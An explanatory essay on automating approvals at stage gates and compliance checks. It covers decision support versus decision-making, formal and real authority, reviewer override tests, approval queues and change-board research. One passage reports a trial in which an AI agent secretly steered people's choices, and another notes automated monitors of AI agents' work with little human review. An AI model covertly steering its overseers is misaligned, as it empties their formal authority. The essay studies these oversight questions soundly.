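# Automated approval of stage gates and compliance decisions: where decision support ends and decision-making begins

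## What are stage gates and compliance checks, and what does an approval do?

A gate is a fixed point that a project or request may not pass until someone approves it. Companies put gates between the phases of developing a product, and before they buy software or release money. Governments put them before the start of construction and the issue of grants and licences. An applicant or project team prepares a file, and reviewers compare it with a set of requirements. A named person then gives the sign-off, usually a signature, which makes the approval or refusal effective.

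Much of a review is reading documents and checking them against requirements, and software can now do a good deal of that. Whether software may also give the approval is a separate question that depends on what an approval does.

### The stage-gate model

The best-known system of gates comes from Robert G. Cooper, who presented it in *Stage-gate systems* (1990) as a tool for managing new products. He counts a NASA-based process of the 1960s as the first generation of such systems.

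The model alternates work and decisions. In the current version, described in Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model*, a major project starts with a search for ideas and then passes through five stages, with a gate before each: a quick look at the concept, a business case, development, testing, and launch. Each stage costs more than the one before it, but the company also knows more by then. Cooper compares this to five-card stud poker, where the bets rise as the players see more cards.

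At each gate, the project team presents its deliverables, the research findings, test results and plans that the company asked for in advance. The gatekeepers, senior managers who control the money and staff for the next stage, judge the deliverables against criteria. *Stage-Gate*, by the British innovation network KTN, gives a simple example in which the deliverable is a forecast of market growth and the criterion is growth of at least 6%.

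Some criteria are knock-out questions, and a single "no" can kill the project. Gatekeepers score the others, often from 0 to 10, and add up the points. Bortoluzzi's *Management of Innovation* lecture slides reproduce a scorecard for a project named Monty-21. Eight evaluators rated it on six criteria, and their totals ran from 24 to 42 out of 60. One evaluator gave it ten points for reward against risk, and four gave it none. The average total was 34.4, or 57%, and the decision was "go". According to the article that the slides reproduce, companies find the score useful for ranking projects but get more out of the discussion among the executives who produce it.

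Gatekeepers choose among four outcomes. Go sends the project into the next stage, kill ends it, hold parks it for a later look, and recycle returns it to the team for more work. A go also sets the budget, the headcount, the timetable and the date of the next gate, because Cooper wants to avoid "approval without resources". McKinsey's *Make milestones matter with 'decision gates'* makes the same point more forcefully, arguing that everyone in the room should understand that approving a project amounts to signing a large cheque. It also criticises companies for rarely holding back the money at an ordinary stage gate.

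Cooper cites a global survey in which about 54% of firms used this process or a similar one. He owns the trademark in Canada and Europe, so his claims about the process's benefits need more caution than the survey figure. The format has spread well beyond products, and Stage-Gate International, the consultancy Cooper co-founded, lists mergers, grant programmes and government programmes among its uses.

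### Compliance checks and risk thresholds

Gatekeepers who approve a product launch have to guess how customers will behave, and sensible managers can disagree about that, as the evaluators of Monty-21 did. A compliance check is narrower because it only tests whether a submission meets stated rules, such as a building code or a security policy. It resembles what O'Reilly's *Gates Types and Their Components* calls a rigid gate, where a project must meet every necessary criterion to continue.

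California law calls a decision "ministerial" when an official merely applies the law to the facts as presented. Under the California Code of Regulations' section *Ministerial*, the official uses only fixed standards or objective measurements and may not bring in a personal view of whether or how the project should go ahead. A companion section, *Ministerial Projects*, presumes that issuing a building permit is ministerial unless local law adds some discretion. Without that discretion, the official must issue the permit if the plans meet the code.

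Ministerial projects are also exempt from the state's environmental review, so people go to court over whether a project counts as ministerial. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a suit against a county that had been approving permits for new wells without such a review. The plaintiffs argued that the decision was discretionary because the county could refuse a permit or demand changes on environmental grounds. The same argument can arise at almost any gate, because a form that looks like a checklist may include an item that requires judgement.

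A risk threshold is a measured limit whose crossing should trigger approval, refusal or a stop. A bank's exposure limit, for example, caps what the bank will lend to any one borrower. The bank adds each new loan to what the borrower already owes and stops a loan that would take the total over the cap. The addition is trivial, but somebody had to choose the cap, and somebody may have the power to allow an exception. Crossing a threshold also does not have to settle the case. *AI Powered Stage Gate* (Cooper, 2026) recommends an early review when a project's economic value or risk moves outside preset bands, with the gatekeepers still making the decision.

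### Four acts under one signature

To approve something is to establish facts, apply criteria to them, accept the remaining risk, and commit money or authority. These are different kinds of work, which is easy to miss because one signature usually covers all four.

*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026), a paper on automating such reviews, lists what each specialist would examine when a company wants to buy payroll software from an outside supplier. Procurement compares the offers, looks into the supplier, screens for sanctions and totals the cost over three years. Legal checks for liability terms, someone with authority to sign, and an agreement on handling personal data. Security examines identity controls, monitoring and known vulnerabilities.

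Some of the facts can simply be looked up, such as whether the supplier is on a sanctions list. Others take interpretation, as when the data agreement exists only as a draft, or the contract promises "reasonable" help if the company later wants to leave. Errors in the facts carry through the rest of the review, since a rule applied correctly to a false fact still gives a wrong answer.

Applying a criterion is calculation if the company has written it as a condition, such as "the cost is below the ceiling", "the agreement is signed" or "no critical vulnerability is open". A criterion like "adequate support" can't be calculated until someone defines it. Until then the reviewer is using judgement, even if the form offers only a tick box.

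Now suppose the software passes on everything except the supplier's instructions for recovering from an outage, which are unfinished. If the company buys now, it will run the payroll for some weeks without complete instructions. Whether to buy depends on how much the company minds a missed payday compared with another month on the old system, and that is a judgement about what it is willing to risk. Four of the five outcomes in Canale's scheme correspond roughly to Cooper's go, recycle, hold and kill. The fifth, a go with reservations, covers cases like this one. The project proceeds, and the defect stays on the record with a condition attached, such as finishing the instructions before the switch-over.

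In Canale's scheme, a reviewer may accept a defect in this way only under a mandate, which states the limits within which a person or system has authority to approve. The mandate must cover that gate and project phase, and the policy must permit accepting that particular defect. With these rules, even accepting a risk can become a matter of looking up whether it is allowed. Whoever wrote the mandate made the judgement earlier, for a whole class of cases, without seeing this one.

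Committing the money is mechanically the easiest of the four acts, since a program can issue a purchase order instantly. But the order is binding only with authority, which correct analysis cannot create. Canale therefore separates a system's proposal from the mechanism that makes a commitment effective. That mechanism can block a proposal that goes beyond the mandate.

### False approvals and false refusals

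A gate can fail through a false approval, which lets through a case it should have stopped, or a false refusal, which stops a case it should have let through. Refusing a deficient project is a success, and Canale scores it as one. Canale also counts as false approvals projects that go ahead when they should have been reworked or suspended, so the term covers sound projects that proceed too early as well as bad ones.

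The two errors harm different people. If the payroll supplier stores data carelessly and bank details leak, the false approval harms the employees as well as the company, and most of them had no part in the review. When a city approves an unsafe building, the occupants are in danger. A false refusal first harms the applicant, who loses the project or pays for land that stands empty. The company may lose money too, but it never learns how much, because a product it cancelled has no sales figures. Reviewers therefore probably hear about their false approvals much more often than their false refusals, which gives a cautious reviewer a reason to refuse.

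For a reviewer of given skill, fewer errors of one kind generally mean more of the other. A reviewer who refuses everything, for example, makes no false approvals. Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, argue that early American stage-gate systems deliberately gave priority to avoiding false approvals, to protect scarce capital, while Chinese firms in fast-growing markets gave priority to avoiding false refusals. The account of Chinese practice rests partly on Zhao's own observations. Cooper and Zhao want gatekeepers to ask whether there is a good reason not to move ahead. If there is none, the project gets a conditional go, and customer trials and technical tests show whether the decision was right.

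In support, they cite a survey finding that only 30% of projects approved for development succeed in the market. This is good evidence that gatekeepers find success hard to predict, but it cannot show how many of the killed projects would have done well. The proposal also requires mistakes to be easy to reverse, which is true of a prototype but not of a leak of bank details or a building with too few fire exits.

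### Three kinds of system

People who talk about AI at gates may mean quite different kinds of software. A rule engine applies rules that people wrote beforehand, such as refusing approval if the three-year cost exceeds the ceiling. The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone who can read the rules can see why.

A statistical model learns from past cases and returns a score or a probability. Cooper describes models that estimate a new product's chance of success from the factors behind earlier successes. Someone still has to choose the score at which a project passes.

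A language-model agent combines a large language model, which interprets and generates text, with tools for opening files, querying other systems and taking actions. It can carry out many steps with little human guidance. It can interpret a contract that no rule engine could handle, but it can also misread it, and two runs on the same file may give different results.

Canale proposes combining agents with rule engines. An agent searches the file for facts and interprets the prose, a rule engine applies the parts of company policy that have been written as rules, and a separate service checks the mandate. Cases with inadequate evidence, or outside the mandate, go to a person, a hand-over called escalation.

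Cooper (2006), in *Winning at new products*, described automated stage-gate tools as decision-support systems, which supply information while a person decides. Twenty years later, Cooper would let AI score the project and recommend an outcome at the gate meeting, but not vote. Cooper (2025), in *Stage-Gate Agentic*, expects agents to assemble in hours or days a business case that used to take weeks. At that speed the meeting may cost more than the work it authorises, and one manager likened it to "convening an executive meeting to approve a Google search". Cooper would cut the five stages to three and automate part of the work at the gates. Strategic alignment, the appetite for risk and final accountability would stay with people. The inventor of the model would therefore automate most of the first two of the four acts in an approval and leave the last two to the gatekeepers.

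### The question as practitioners put it

In an August 2025 discussion on ProjectManagement.com, *Should governance frameworks allow AI to auto-approve or reject project decisions?*, Pimentel Sosa invited other project managers to imagine AI checking compliance, resources or risk thresholds and "approving gates instantly". He asked who would be accountable if something then went wrong: the project manager, the office that oversees the company's projects, or the machine.

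Most of those who replied wanted the system to advise and a person to decide. Luis Branco, who runs a consultancy in Portugal, wrote that nobody can delegate accountability to a system. Aaron Porter, an IT director in Utah, thought there might be a case for letting the AI decide if someone could identify criteria on which it does so with an acceptable margin of error. Until then, he thought it should only support decisions, and people should check its answers before passing them on.

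A handful of forum posts can't show what the profession thinks, but these two replies raise different concerns. Porter's condition is about error, so measurements could one day show that a system meets it. Branco's objection would apply equally to a system that never made a mistake, because it is about who is accountable for the result.

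## When does a recommendation become a decision?

Most of the project managers in that discussion assumed that a person still makes the decision when a system only advises. They are correct if deciding means having the authority to say yes or no. But a manager who signs forty recommendations a day without opening the files has very little control over what the company buys, even though her name is on every approval.

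The label "decision support" covers both software that looks up one supplier on a sanctions list and software that reads the whole file, ranks the offers and fills in the approval form. A person signs in both cases, so the label doesn't help much in telling a recommendation from a decision. How much that person decides depends on what the software has already settled and whether the person knows enough to disagree.

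### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing work between people and computers has ten levels. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how a distant operator and a computer should control an undersea vehicle and its mechanical arm.

At level one the person makes every decision. Over the next three levels the computer lists the options, narrows them down and suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion once the person approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level seven upwards it acts first. At seven it always informs the person afterwards, at eight only if the person asks, and at nine only if its program selects the case for reporting, while at ten the person has no part in the decision.

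Sheridan later explained, in O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the levels were a reply to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. The two engineers never intended them as design guidance, but the scale became influential. Writing for the STS Roundtable in 2020, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected that it only fits situations where more automation means less human control. Suppose a system reads a 200-page contract and shows the manager every clause that departs from the company's standard terms. The system has automated a lot of work, and it gives her more control over the purchase than skimming the contract herself would.

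A revision in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) deals with part of this problem by separating four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The contract reader is highly automated in the first two stages and hardly at all in the third. If the purchase order goes out the moment the manager clicks "approve", the last stage is automated too. The stages roughly match the four acts that a signature covers, except that accepting a risk has no stage of its own and falls under choosing.

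Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A manager who used to read contracts and now reads summaries has a different job, even though a chart of the four stages would show her making the choice in both cases.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A head of state, for example, has formal authority over far more decisions than she can control.

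Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must pick one project or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and some are bad enough that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because a project she picked blindly would probably be worse. So he gets his way with probability (1 − E) × e.

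If a review system takes the subordinate's place and always has a proposal, e is 1. A manager who looks closely enough to form her own view in one case out of five still signs every approval, but the system has real authority in the other 80%.

How closely a superior examines proposals depends on how good they are. Let B be the profit from the project she would pick if she were informed, α the fraction of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and e the probability that the subordinate is informed. In the model, raising her own probability of being informed is worth (1 − αe)B per unit of probability. With e at 1 and α at 0.90, becoming informed is worth a tenth of B. If the system improves until α is 0.99, becoming informed is worth only a hundredth of B.

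The manager now has only a tenth as much reason to check, so she can sensibly spend the time on something else. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking, because she is right to check less, provided she is right about α. But if she rarely checks, she collects little evidence about α, and the system could get worse without her noticing, for instance because suppliers have changed how they write contracts.

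Overload and urgency also shift real authority to subordinates. A superior who supervises more people has less attention for each. In Aghion and Tirole's model, when delay costs money, she weighs the profit lost by waiting against the chance of discovering something. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she stops looking and approves, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves at once. They observe that outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it. Gatekeepers who first hear of a project on the day of the gate meeting are in much the same position.

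The kind of information also matters. Hard information is something the superior can verify immediately and without effort, while soft information is only a suggestion. A link to the clause that limits the supplier's liability is fairly hard, and a score of 87 is soft. Even a superior who knows nothing about the projects keeps some control if she refuses to sign until she has hard information that rules out the worst ones.

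The model fits software imperfectly. Its subordinate has interests of his own, such as his career, whereas a review system's developers may have tuned it for something the company cares less about, such as quick turnaround. The system also makes mistakes. Either problem would lower α. In the model, handing over formal authority also makes the subordinate investigate harder and makes him more willing to take the job. Neither benefit has much to do with software, so the case for delegating to it has to rest on other grounds, such as saved time or better decisions.

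*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI companies and warns that formal human authorisation may not guarantee a human decision. It cites a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time, though that figure alone doesn't show how often they would have chosen it anyway.

### One supplier, five arrangements

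In the earlier example, a payroll supplier has not finished its instructions for recovering from an outage. A purchasing manager has formal authority over the purchase, and the company can choose how much the review system does.

If the system only lists facts and the list is complete, the manager makes the decision, because she applies the criteria, accepts or refuses the risk, and commits the money. Suppose the list shows the price, the sanctions check and the signed data agreement but leaves out the recovery instructions. She will then approve the supplier without knowing that there was a risk to accept, and whoever chose the items on the list will have made part of the decision. *From Traditional to AI-Augmented Project Management* (Kocet and Vrečko, 2026) argues that AI systems influence which risks managers see and which alternatives get priority. The paper is conceptual and offers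 no measurements, but the omitted instructions show how this could happen.

In the next arrangement, the system recommends approval. The purchase still waits for her signature, but in practice she has real authority only over the files she investigates, and the system has it over the rest. The label is most misleading here, because the same screen and button can go with a careful review or with none. To tell which, an observer would have to know how much time she has and whether the recommendation mentions the unfinished instructions in a form she can check.

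The company might then let the purchase proceed unless someone objects within a day, which is level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The manager may see exactly the same recommendation as before, and she can still refuse, but doing nothing now lets the purchase through. Previously, a full inbox or a day's illness would have held it up. Her formal authority is now only a veto with a deadline, and the system controls the outcome of every case she doesn't get to.

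If the system approves a purchase and then reports it, the system has formal authority over that purchase, within the mandate the company has set. The manager can still step in afterwards, but the contract exists and cancelling it costs money. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The superior reverses a decision only when the loss from letting it stand is greater than the cost of undoing it. Suppose cancelling costs €20,000, and the manager learns that a rival supplier would have saved the company €15,000. She would have refused the purchase beforehand, but now she lets it stand. The company therefore accepts losses of up to €20,000 on such a purchase, although nobody decided that it should accept worse suppliers.

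Finally, the system may approve purchases and report only exceptions to her. She can't reverse a purchase she never hears about, so her control also depends on what counts as an exception. If the company's rule is "report every purchase with an open defect", she will hear about the payroll supplier, provided the system notices the defect. If the system reports only cases in which its confidence is low, she won't hear about mistakes it makes with high confidence.

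She therefore loses formal authority when the purchase no longer needs her consent. She loses all of it under "approves and reports" and part of it under the one-day veto. She can lose real authority while still signing everything, because real authority depends on having the information and the time to use it.

### A test for whether the reviewer decides

One way to find out who controls the decisions is to count how often the manager overrules the system. Aghion and Tirole suggest such a count, but caution that subordinates censor themselves when they know a proposal will fail. If developers retrain the system on the manager's refusals, it will similarly stop recommending what she refuses, and the count will fall even though her influence has grown.

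The count of overrides also treats good and bad corrections alike, which is a worse defect. A more useful test is whether the person overrules the system more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations to approve or refuse, and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer overrules 2 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 18 of the 180 correct ones. Her overrides are no better than random, because she overrules 10% of each group. Yet her overall override rate, also 10%, looks like healthy scepticism.

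She has also made things worse. Eighteen wrong recommendations survived, and she turned 18 correct ones into mistakes, so the company ends up with 36 wrong outcomes where it would have had 20 without her. Two other reviewers who also overrule 20 cases show how much the overall rate conceals:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overruled (of 20) | Correct recommendations overruled (of 180) | Wrong outcomes after review |
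|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, the reviewer above | 2 (10%) | 18 (10%) | 36 |
| B | 6 (30%) | 14 (8%) | 28 |
| C | 12 (60%) | 8 (4%) | 16 |

Reviewer B passes the test because she is almost four times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a correct one. She still adds more mistakes than she removes, because there are nine correct recommendations for every wrong one. To reduce the total number of mistakes, she would have to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a correct one, as Reviewer C is. So the test can show that a person is exercising judgement, but not that the review is worth having.

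If all 200 recommendations were approvals, B stopped six bad suppliers and turned away 14 good ones. Her review is worth having if a bad supplier costs the company more than about 2.3 times as much as losing a good one.

The test needs a fair number of cases. A reviewer who overruled one recommendation in ten at random would still catch four or more of the 20 wrong ones about 13% of the time, at least twice the two expected by chance. The test also requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and at many gates nobody finds out for months, if ever. A seeded-flaw test avoids this second problem by planting known defects among the real cases.

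Pistillo and colleagues propose reporting the share of planted flawed proposals that people override. A reviewer who refuses everything would score perfectly on this measure, so the override rate for sound proposals is also needed. They also caution that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate everyday performance.

A low score can reflect forbearance as well as rubber-stamping. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, where an informed superior deliberately leaves minor matters alone. For example, a manager who notices that the system picked a slightly more expensive supplier may reasonably decide that the difference isn't worth disputing. The test should therefore count only mistakes that the company would want someone to correct.

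When the system reports only exceptions, the count must include the cases that never reached the manager. If four of the 20 wrong approvals come to her and she stops all four, her record on the cases she saw is perfect, but the company caught only 20% of the mistakes. The other 16 went through because the reporting rule didn't send them to her.

### Writing the rule is deciding

A committee may have debated that rule, or an engineer may have accepted the vendor's default setting during installation. Either way, somebody determined what would happen to the 16 suppliers before any of them applied.

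Thresholds work in the same way. Suppose a company receives 1,000 supplier requests a year, and its system approves the 600 that score at least 80. If someone lowers the threshold to 75, the system approves 700. If eight of the extra 100 are suppliers the company should have stopped, the person who moved the threshold has accepted eight false approvals a year in exchange for 92 sound approvals that no longer wait for a reviewer. Changing the setting may take only a minute, but it decides 100 cases a year without anyone reviewing them.

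A default can matter even more. If the manager has time to answer only one notice in ten, the other nine requests wait under a rule of "no purchase without consent" but go through under "purchase unless someone objects." Whoever chose the default decided those nine outcomes, since the system's advice and the manager's diligence are the same in both cases.

People's share of the decision can shrink further when an automated filter selects which cases they see. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work in a week, and people review about 50. The filter determines what happens to the rest, however carefully people read those 50. These are checks for misbehaviour rather than requests for approval, but the same would be true at a busy gate.

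Such choices do have an advantage over a manager's individual approvals, because the company can examine them before they take effect. For example, it can apply the threshold of 75 to last year's requests and see which suppliers would have passed.

### Is every automated decision then a human one?

If the person who wrote the rule decided the cases, then software might seem never to decide anything. A company could then say that its gates involve no automated decisions, only human decisions that a machine carries out later.

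The author of a simple rule comes close to deciding each case in advance. If the rule is "refuse when the three-year cost exceeds €500,000", she could have worked out the answer for any file herself, and the rule engine only does it faster. But she may not have foreseen a supplier whose bid is €501,000 because it includes training that every rival charges for separately. That bid fails because she decided that bids over the ceiling should fail, without anyone having considered whether this one should.

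The argument gets weaker when the system does more of the interpreting. Someone who sets a statistical model's threshold at 80 has chosen how strict to be, but may not know why one supplier scores 79 and another 81. With a language-model agent, the author might write only "approve if the support terms are adequate". The agent must then interpret "adequate" for this contract, and if a second run gives a different answer, the author can't have chosen both.

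Among people, writing a policy is different from making each decision under it. If a board lets managers buy anything under €50,000 and a manager buys office chairs, the board decided who could buy and up to what amount, but the manager chose the chairs. The board can still be responsible for a foolish policy.

The same division applies to software. A person decides the rule, and the system decides each case in which its output takes effect without anyone considering that case. The share of the decision that is the rule's author's own depends on how much of the outcome she could have predicted from the rule and the file. With the cost ceiling, she could have predicted almost all of it. With "adequate support", she has handed over most of the judgement along with the work, and a rejected supplier can't learn from her signature on the policy why its terms were inadequate.

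## What are the arguments for and against removing the human sign-off?

Software that reviews files slightly worse than people do may still be worth using for approvals if it answers at once, gives the same answer to the same file, or enforces a limit that nobody can talk their way around. The objections concern what else a company loses when it removes the human sign-off. Each argument is much stronger at some gates than at others.

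### Waiting time

A file that takes two hours to review can wait days for a reviewer. Files arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others, so a backlog sometimes builds up even when the reviewer has enough time on average. The less spare time she has, the longer the backlog lasts, and when she has hardly any, the next rush arrives before she has dealt with the last one.

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, files that arrive at random, and review times that vary a lot. If S is the average review time and ρ is the share of her working time spent on reviews, a file waits an average of S × ρ / (1 − ρ) before she opens it. If reviews average two hours, the wait is two hours when she is busy half the time, eight hours at 80%, 18 at 90% and 38 at 95%. Steadier arrivals would shorten these waits, but the waits would still rise steeply as she approached full load.

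AI increases reviewers' workload by making submissions easier to produce. Suppose reviews take up 45% of a reviewer's time. If the number of files doubles, her workload also doubles, but the average wait rises from 1.6 hours to 18. If reviews already took up more than half her time, files would then arrive faster than she could review them, and the backlog would keep growing.

Software companies are facing this problem early. AI-assisted development has more than doubled the code changes Spotify merges each month, and the company has reviewed its quality controls in response, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes similar pressure on reviewers elsewhere. CircleCI, which sells automated testing, counted 40% more test runs on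 unmerged code on a typical day in August 2026 than in the first quarter, but most teams had not sped up delivery to match, according to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* in its newsletter, Confident Commit (2026).

A committee delays requests even when its workload is light. If it meets every two weeks, the average request waits a week for the next meeting.

But a company can cut most of the waiting and keep the signature. If software prepares the file and cuts the review from two hours to one, the load on a reviewer at 90% drops to 45%, and the average wait falls from 18 hours to about 50 minutes. This works only if she saves the hour on searching and summarising. If she saved it by no longer reading the files, waiting times would fall just as much. If submissions doubled again, she would be back at 90% load, with an average wait of nine hours.

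Waiting time therefore matters most at gates with many small requests, such as code changes, routine purchases and simple permits. A company that decides on five product launches a year has little to gain from approving them automatically, even if it struggles to schedule meetings of its executives.

### What software teams learned about outside approval

The best-known evidence that approvals can take time without preventing failures comes from DORA, a research programme that surveys people who build and run software. At many companies, a senior manager or a committee called a change advisory board must approve changes to live systems before they take effect.

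In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim examined how approval of changes from outside the team related to four measures of performance. Teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver a change, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. The share of changes that failed was unrelated to outside approval. They concluded that such approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

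The following year's survey, DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), distinguished heavy, formal approval from a light process that everyone understood. Respondents whose organisations had the formal kind were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, while those with a clear process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group. Again, the survey found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. DORA's explanation, which fitted the survey data, is that slow approval leads teams to release changes in larger batches, which do more damage when something goes wrong.

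DORA's findings on approval boards would also fit other explanations. DORA measured everything at one time and recruited people through mailing lists and social media, asking them to pass the survey on. More seriously, DORA observes that companies often react to failed releases by adding approvals. Poor performance would then lead to approval boards, and the two would go together even if the boards helped a little. Companies may also set up boards because their systems are unusually risky, in which case an average failure rate would be quite a good result.

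*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), used company records of more than a million changes that 23 financial firms made in 2019. The boards that reviewed major changes approved over 90% of them, and some boards rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. The FCA questioned whether the boards provided much assurance.

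A board's approval rate doesn't show how many incidents it prevents. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 major changes and approves 920, of which 35 cause incidents. If all 80 refused changes would have caused incidents, the board prevented 80. If it refused changes at random, it prevented about three incidents and held up about 77 sound changes. A board that never refuses anything is harder to defend, although engineers may prepare more carefully because they expect its questions.

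Like DORA, the FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. But firms with long-established governance also did better, and those that relied most on DevOps, the fast-release approach DORA studies, had slightly higher failure rates. The FCA thought its sample was too small to draw a conclusion from the DevOps result. Forrester's *The New Change Management* offers a way to reconcile these findings. It found that good change management was strongly associated with system availability, while sending every change to a board made no difference to availability or failures.

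This research is mainly evidence against approval by people far from the work, and none of it tested a system that approves changes without a person. DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team approve each change, with automated tests and limits alongside. A limit might block a change that raises computing costs too much, even if the colleague has approved it. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes and leaves trade-offs between speed and business risk to senior people.

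AI has since put the colleague under pressure too. *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026), a talk on DORA's research, counts code review among the bottlenecks that engineering leaders need to overcome. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) cites a study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, as support for the view that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

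Reviewers may also have more to catch. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that, in DORA's 2025 surveys, AI increased the amount of software teams delivered but often reduced stability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) describes AI as an amplifier of both the strengths of well-run organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. Struggling companies have the most to gain from a shorter queue, but skipping reviews may also be riskiest for them.

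### Consistency

Applicants with identical files should get identical answers, but human reviewers often give them different ones. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. The typical gap between two underwriters was 55% of their average price, as when one quotes €7,250 and the other €12,750. The company's executives had expected about 10%.

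Paper selection at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, is more like a stage-gate decision. In a 2014 experiment, the organisers gave 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (26%). If each committee had accepted papers at random at a rate of 22.5%, roughly the conference's target, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

If every file has one right answer, at least one reviewer is wrong whenever two disagree. Two reviewers who disagree on 26% of files must therefore have an average error rate of at least 13%. The rate could be higher, since they sometimes make the same mistake. A rule engine removes the disagreement, but it can still be wrong often. For example, it could consistently refuse every sound application. A language-model agent, unlike a rule engine, may give different answers on the same file.

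Disagreement can also be useful at an investment gate, where the discussion often matters more than the score. If one executive gives a product ten for technical feasibility and another gives it two, one of them may know about a problem that the others have missed. An automatic score of six would hide that disagreement.

Companies can also make people more consistent by writing the criteria down. Cooper and Edgett (2012), in *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, studied 211 businesses and found that 85% of the best performers had defined criteria for stopping projects, compared with a quarter of the worst. Consistency is therefore a strong reason to automate checks with a right answer, such as whether a building plan meets the code, but a weak reason to automate decisions where reasonable people disagree about the future.

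### Commitment in advance

Product gates exist partly to stop bad projects, but they seem to do this poorly. In about half of the businesses Cooper and Edgett studied, gate meetings tended to end without a decision and served as project updates. Only 37% of respondents said gatekeepers generally made high-quality contributions. Cooper writes that gatekeepers rarely use the kill option, and that many firms never intended to stop a project once it had begun. O'Reilly cites a study in which the number of projects fell significantly from stage to stage, but still calls gate decisions the weakest part of product development.

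One cause is escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone (1998) had managers make go/no-go decisions at each stage of a hypothetical project. Some managers had an innovative product, and others had a slightly smaller, cheaper version of an existing one. Managers were more committed to the innovative project and often kept funding it as it failed.

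A stop rule fixed before anyone becomes attached to the project might prevent this. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five remedies on senior executives who had to decide whether to drop a failing product. Neither better information nor a rule that the executives set for themselves at launch made much difference. A rule set for them in advance worked better, as did bringing in a new person to make the decision, but neither removed the bias completely.

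This supports automation up to a point. Some executives stayed committed to the failing product despite the predetermined rule, so a system that cut off funding automatically might have stopped more of them. But the new decision maker did slightly better than the rule, and a company can bring in a new decision maker without automating anything. People can also design gates that stop projects. *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2021) found that firms that drop projects during development tend to have dedicated portfolio managers and to reward people for abandoning projects efficiently.

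An automatic stop also needs honest, up-to-date figures. *Stage-Gate Escalation* (2020), a study of the former phone maker Sony Ericsson, found that business cases were hard to disprove early on because too little was known. Later, when better information was available, people concentrated on finishing the project and didn't update the business case. A rule such as "stop if expected profit falls below €2 million" would have missed such projects, because the file would still have contained the old figure.

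Continuing a disappointing project is also sometimes correct. Money already spent cannot be recovered, so only the remaining cost matters. Cooper measures this by dividing a project's expected value by the work still to do. A project worth $1 million with 60 person-days left scores about $16,700 per person-day. If its value has halved by the time only ten person-days are left, it scores $50,000. Stopping it because of the lost value would mean giving up an unusually good use of those ten person-days. Cooper therefore compares the score with its forecast path and calls a meeting when it falls short.

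Committing in advance works best when someone outside the project can measure the limit and when crossing it nearly always means the same thing. A bank's exposure limit and a failed safety test meet both conditions, but a sales forecast for a new kind of product does not.

### Cases nobody foresaw

The people who write criteria can't anticipate every file. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers a car, but its author may never have thought about roller skates. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, responded with the example of a working army truck that some citizens want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but keeping it out would do nothing for the park's peace and quiet, and an official with discretion can take the rule's purpose into account.

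Defenders of automation answer that the system can escalate unusual cases to a person. But it would first have to recognise them, and a rule engine would classify the truck as a vehicle without flagging the case as unusual. A language model is more likely to detect that something is odd, though how often it does so has to be measured.

Appeals help mainly with false refusals. A supplier that loses because its price includes training has good reason to appeal, and a person can then look at the case. A supplier that passes because the rules overlooked a new kind of security problem won't appeal. A company that relies on appeals will therefore miss most of the false approvals its rules didn't foresee, unless it checks approved cases itself.

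Officials can also abuse discretion by making exceptions for friends or wearing applicants down with new demands. Lawmakers sometimes remove that discretion, as California generally does for building permits. A human sign-off then can't protect an unusual applicant, because the official has no power to depart from the rule. The argument from unforeseen cases is strongest where the law or company policy gives the reviewer that power and where new kinds of case keep appearing.

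### Satisfying the test without its purpose

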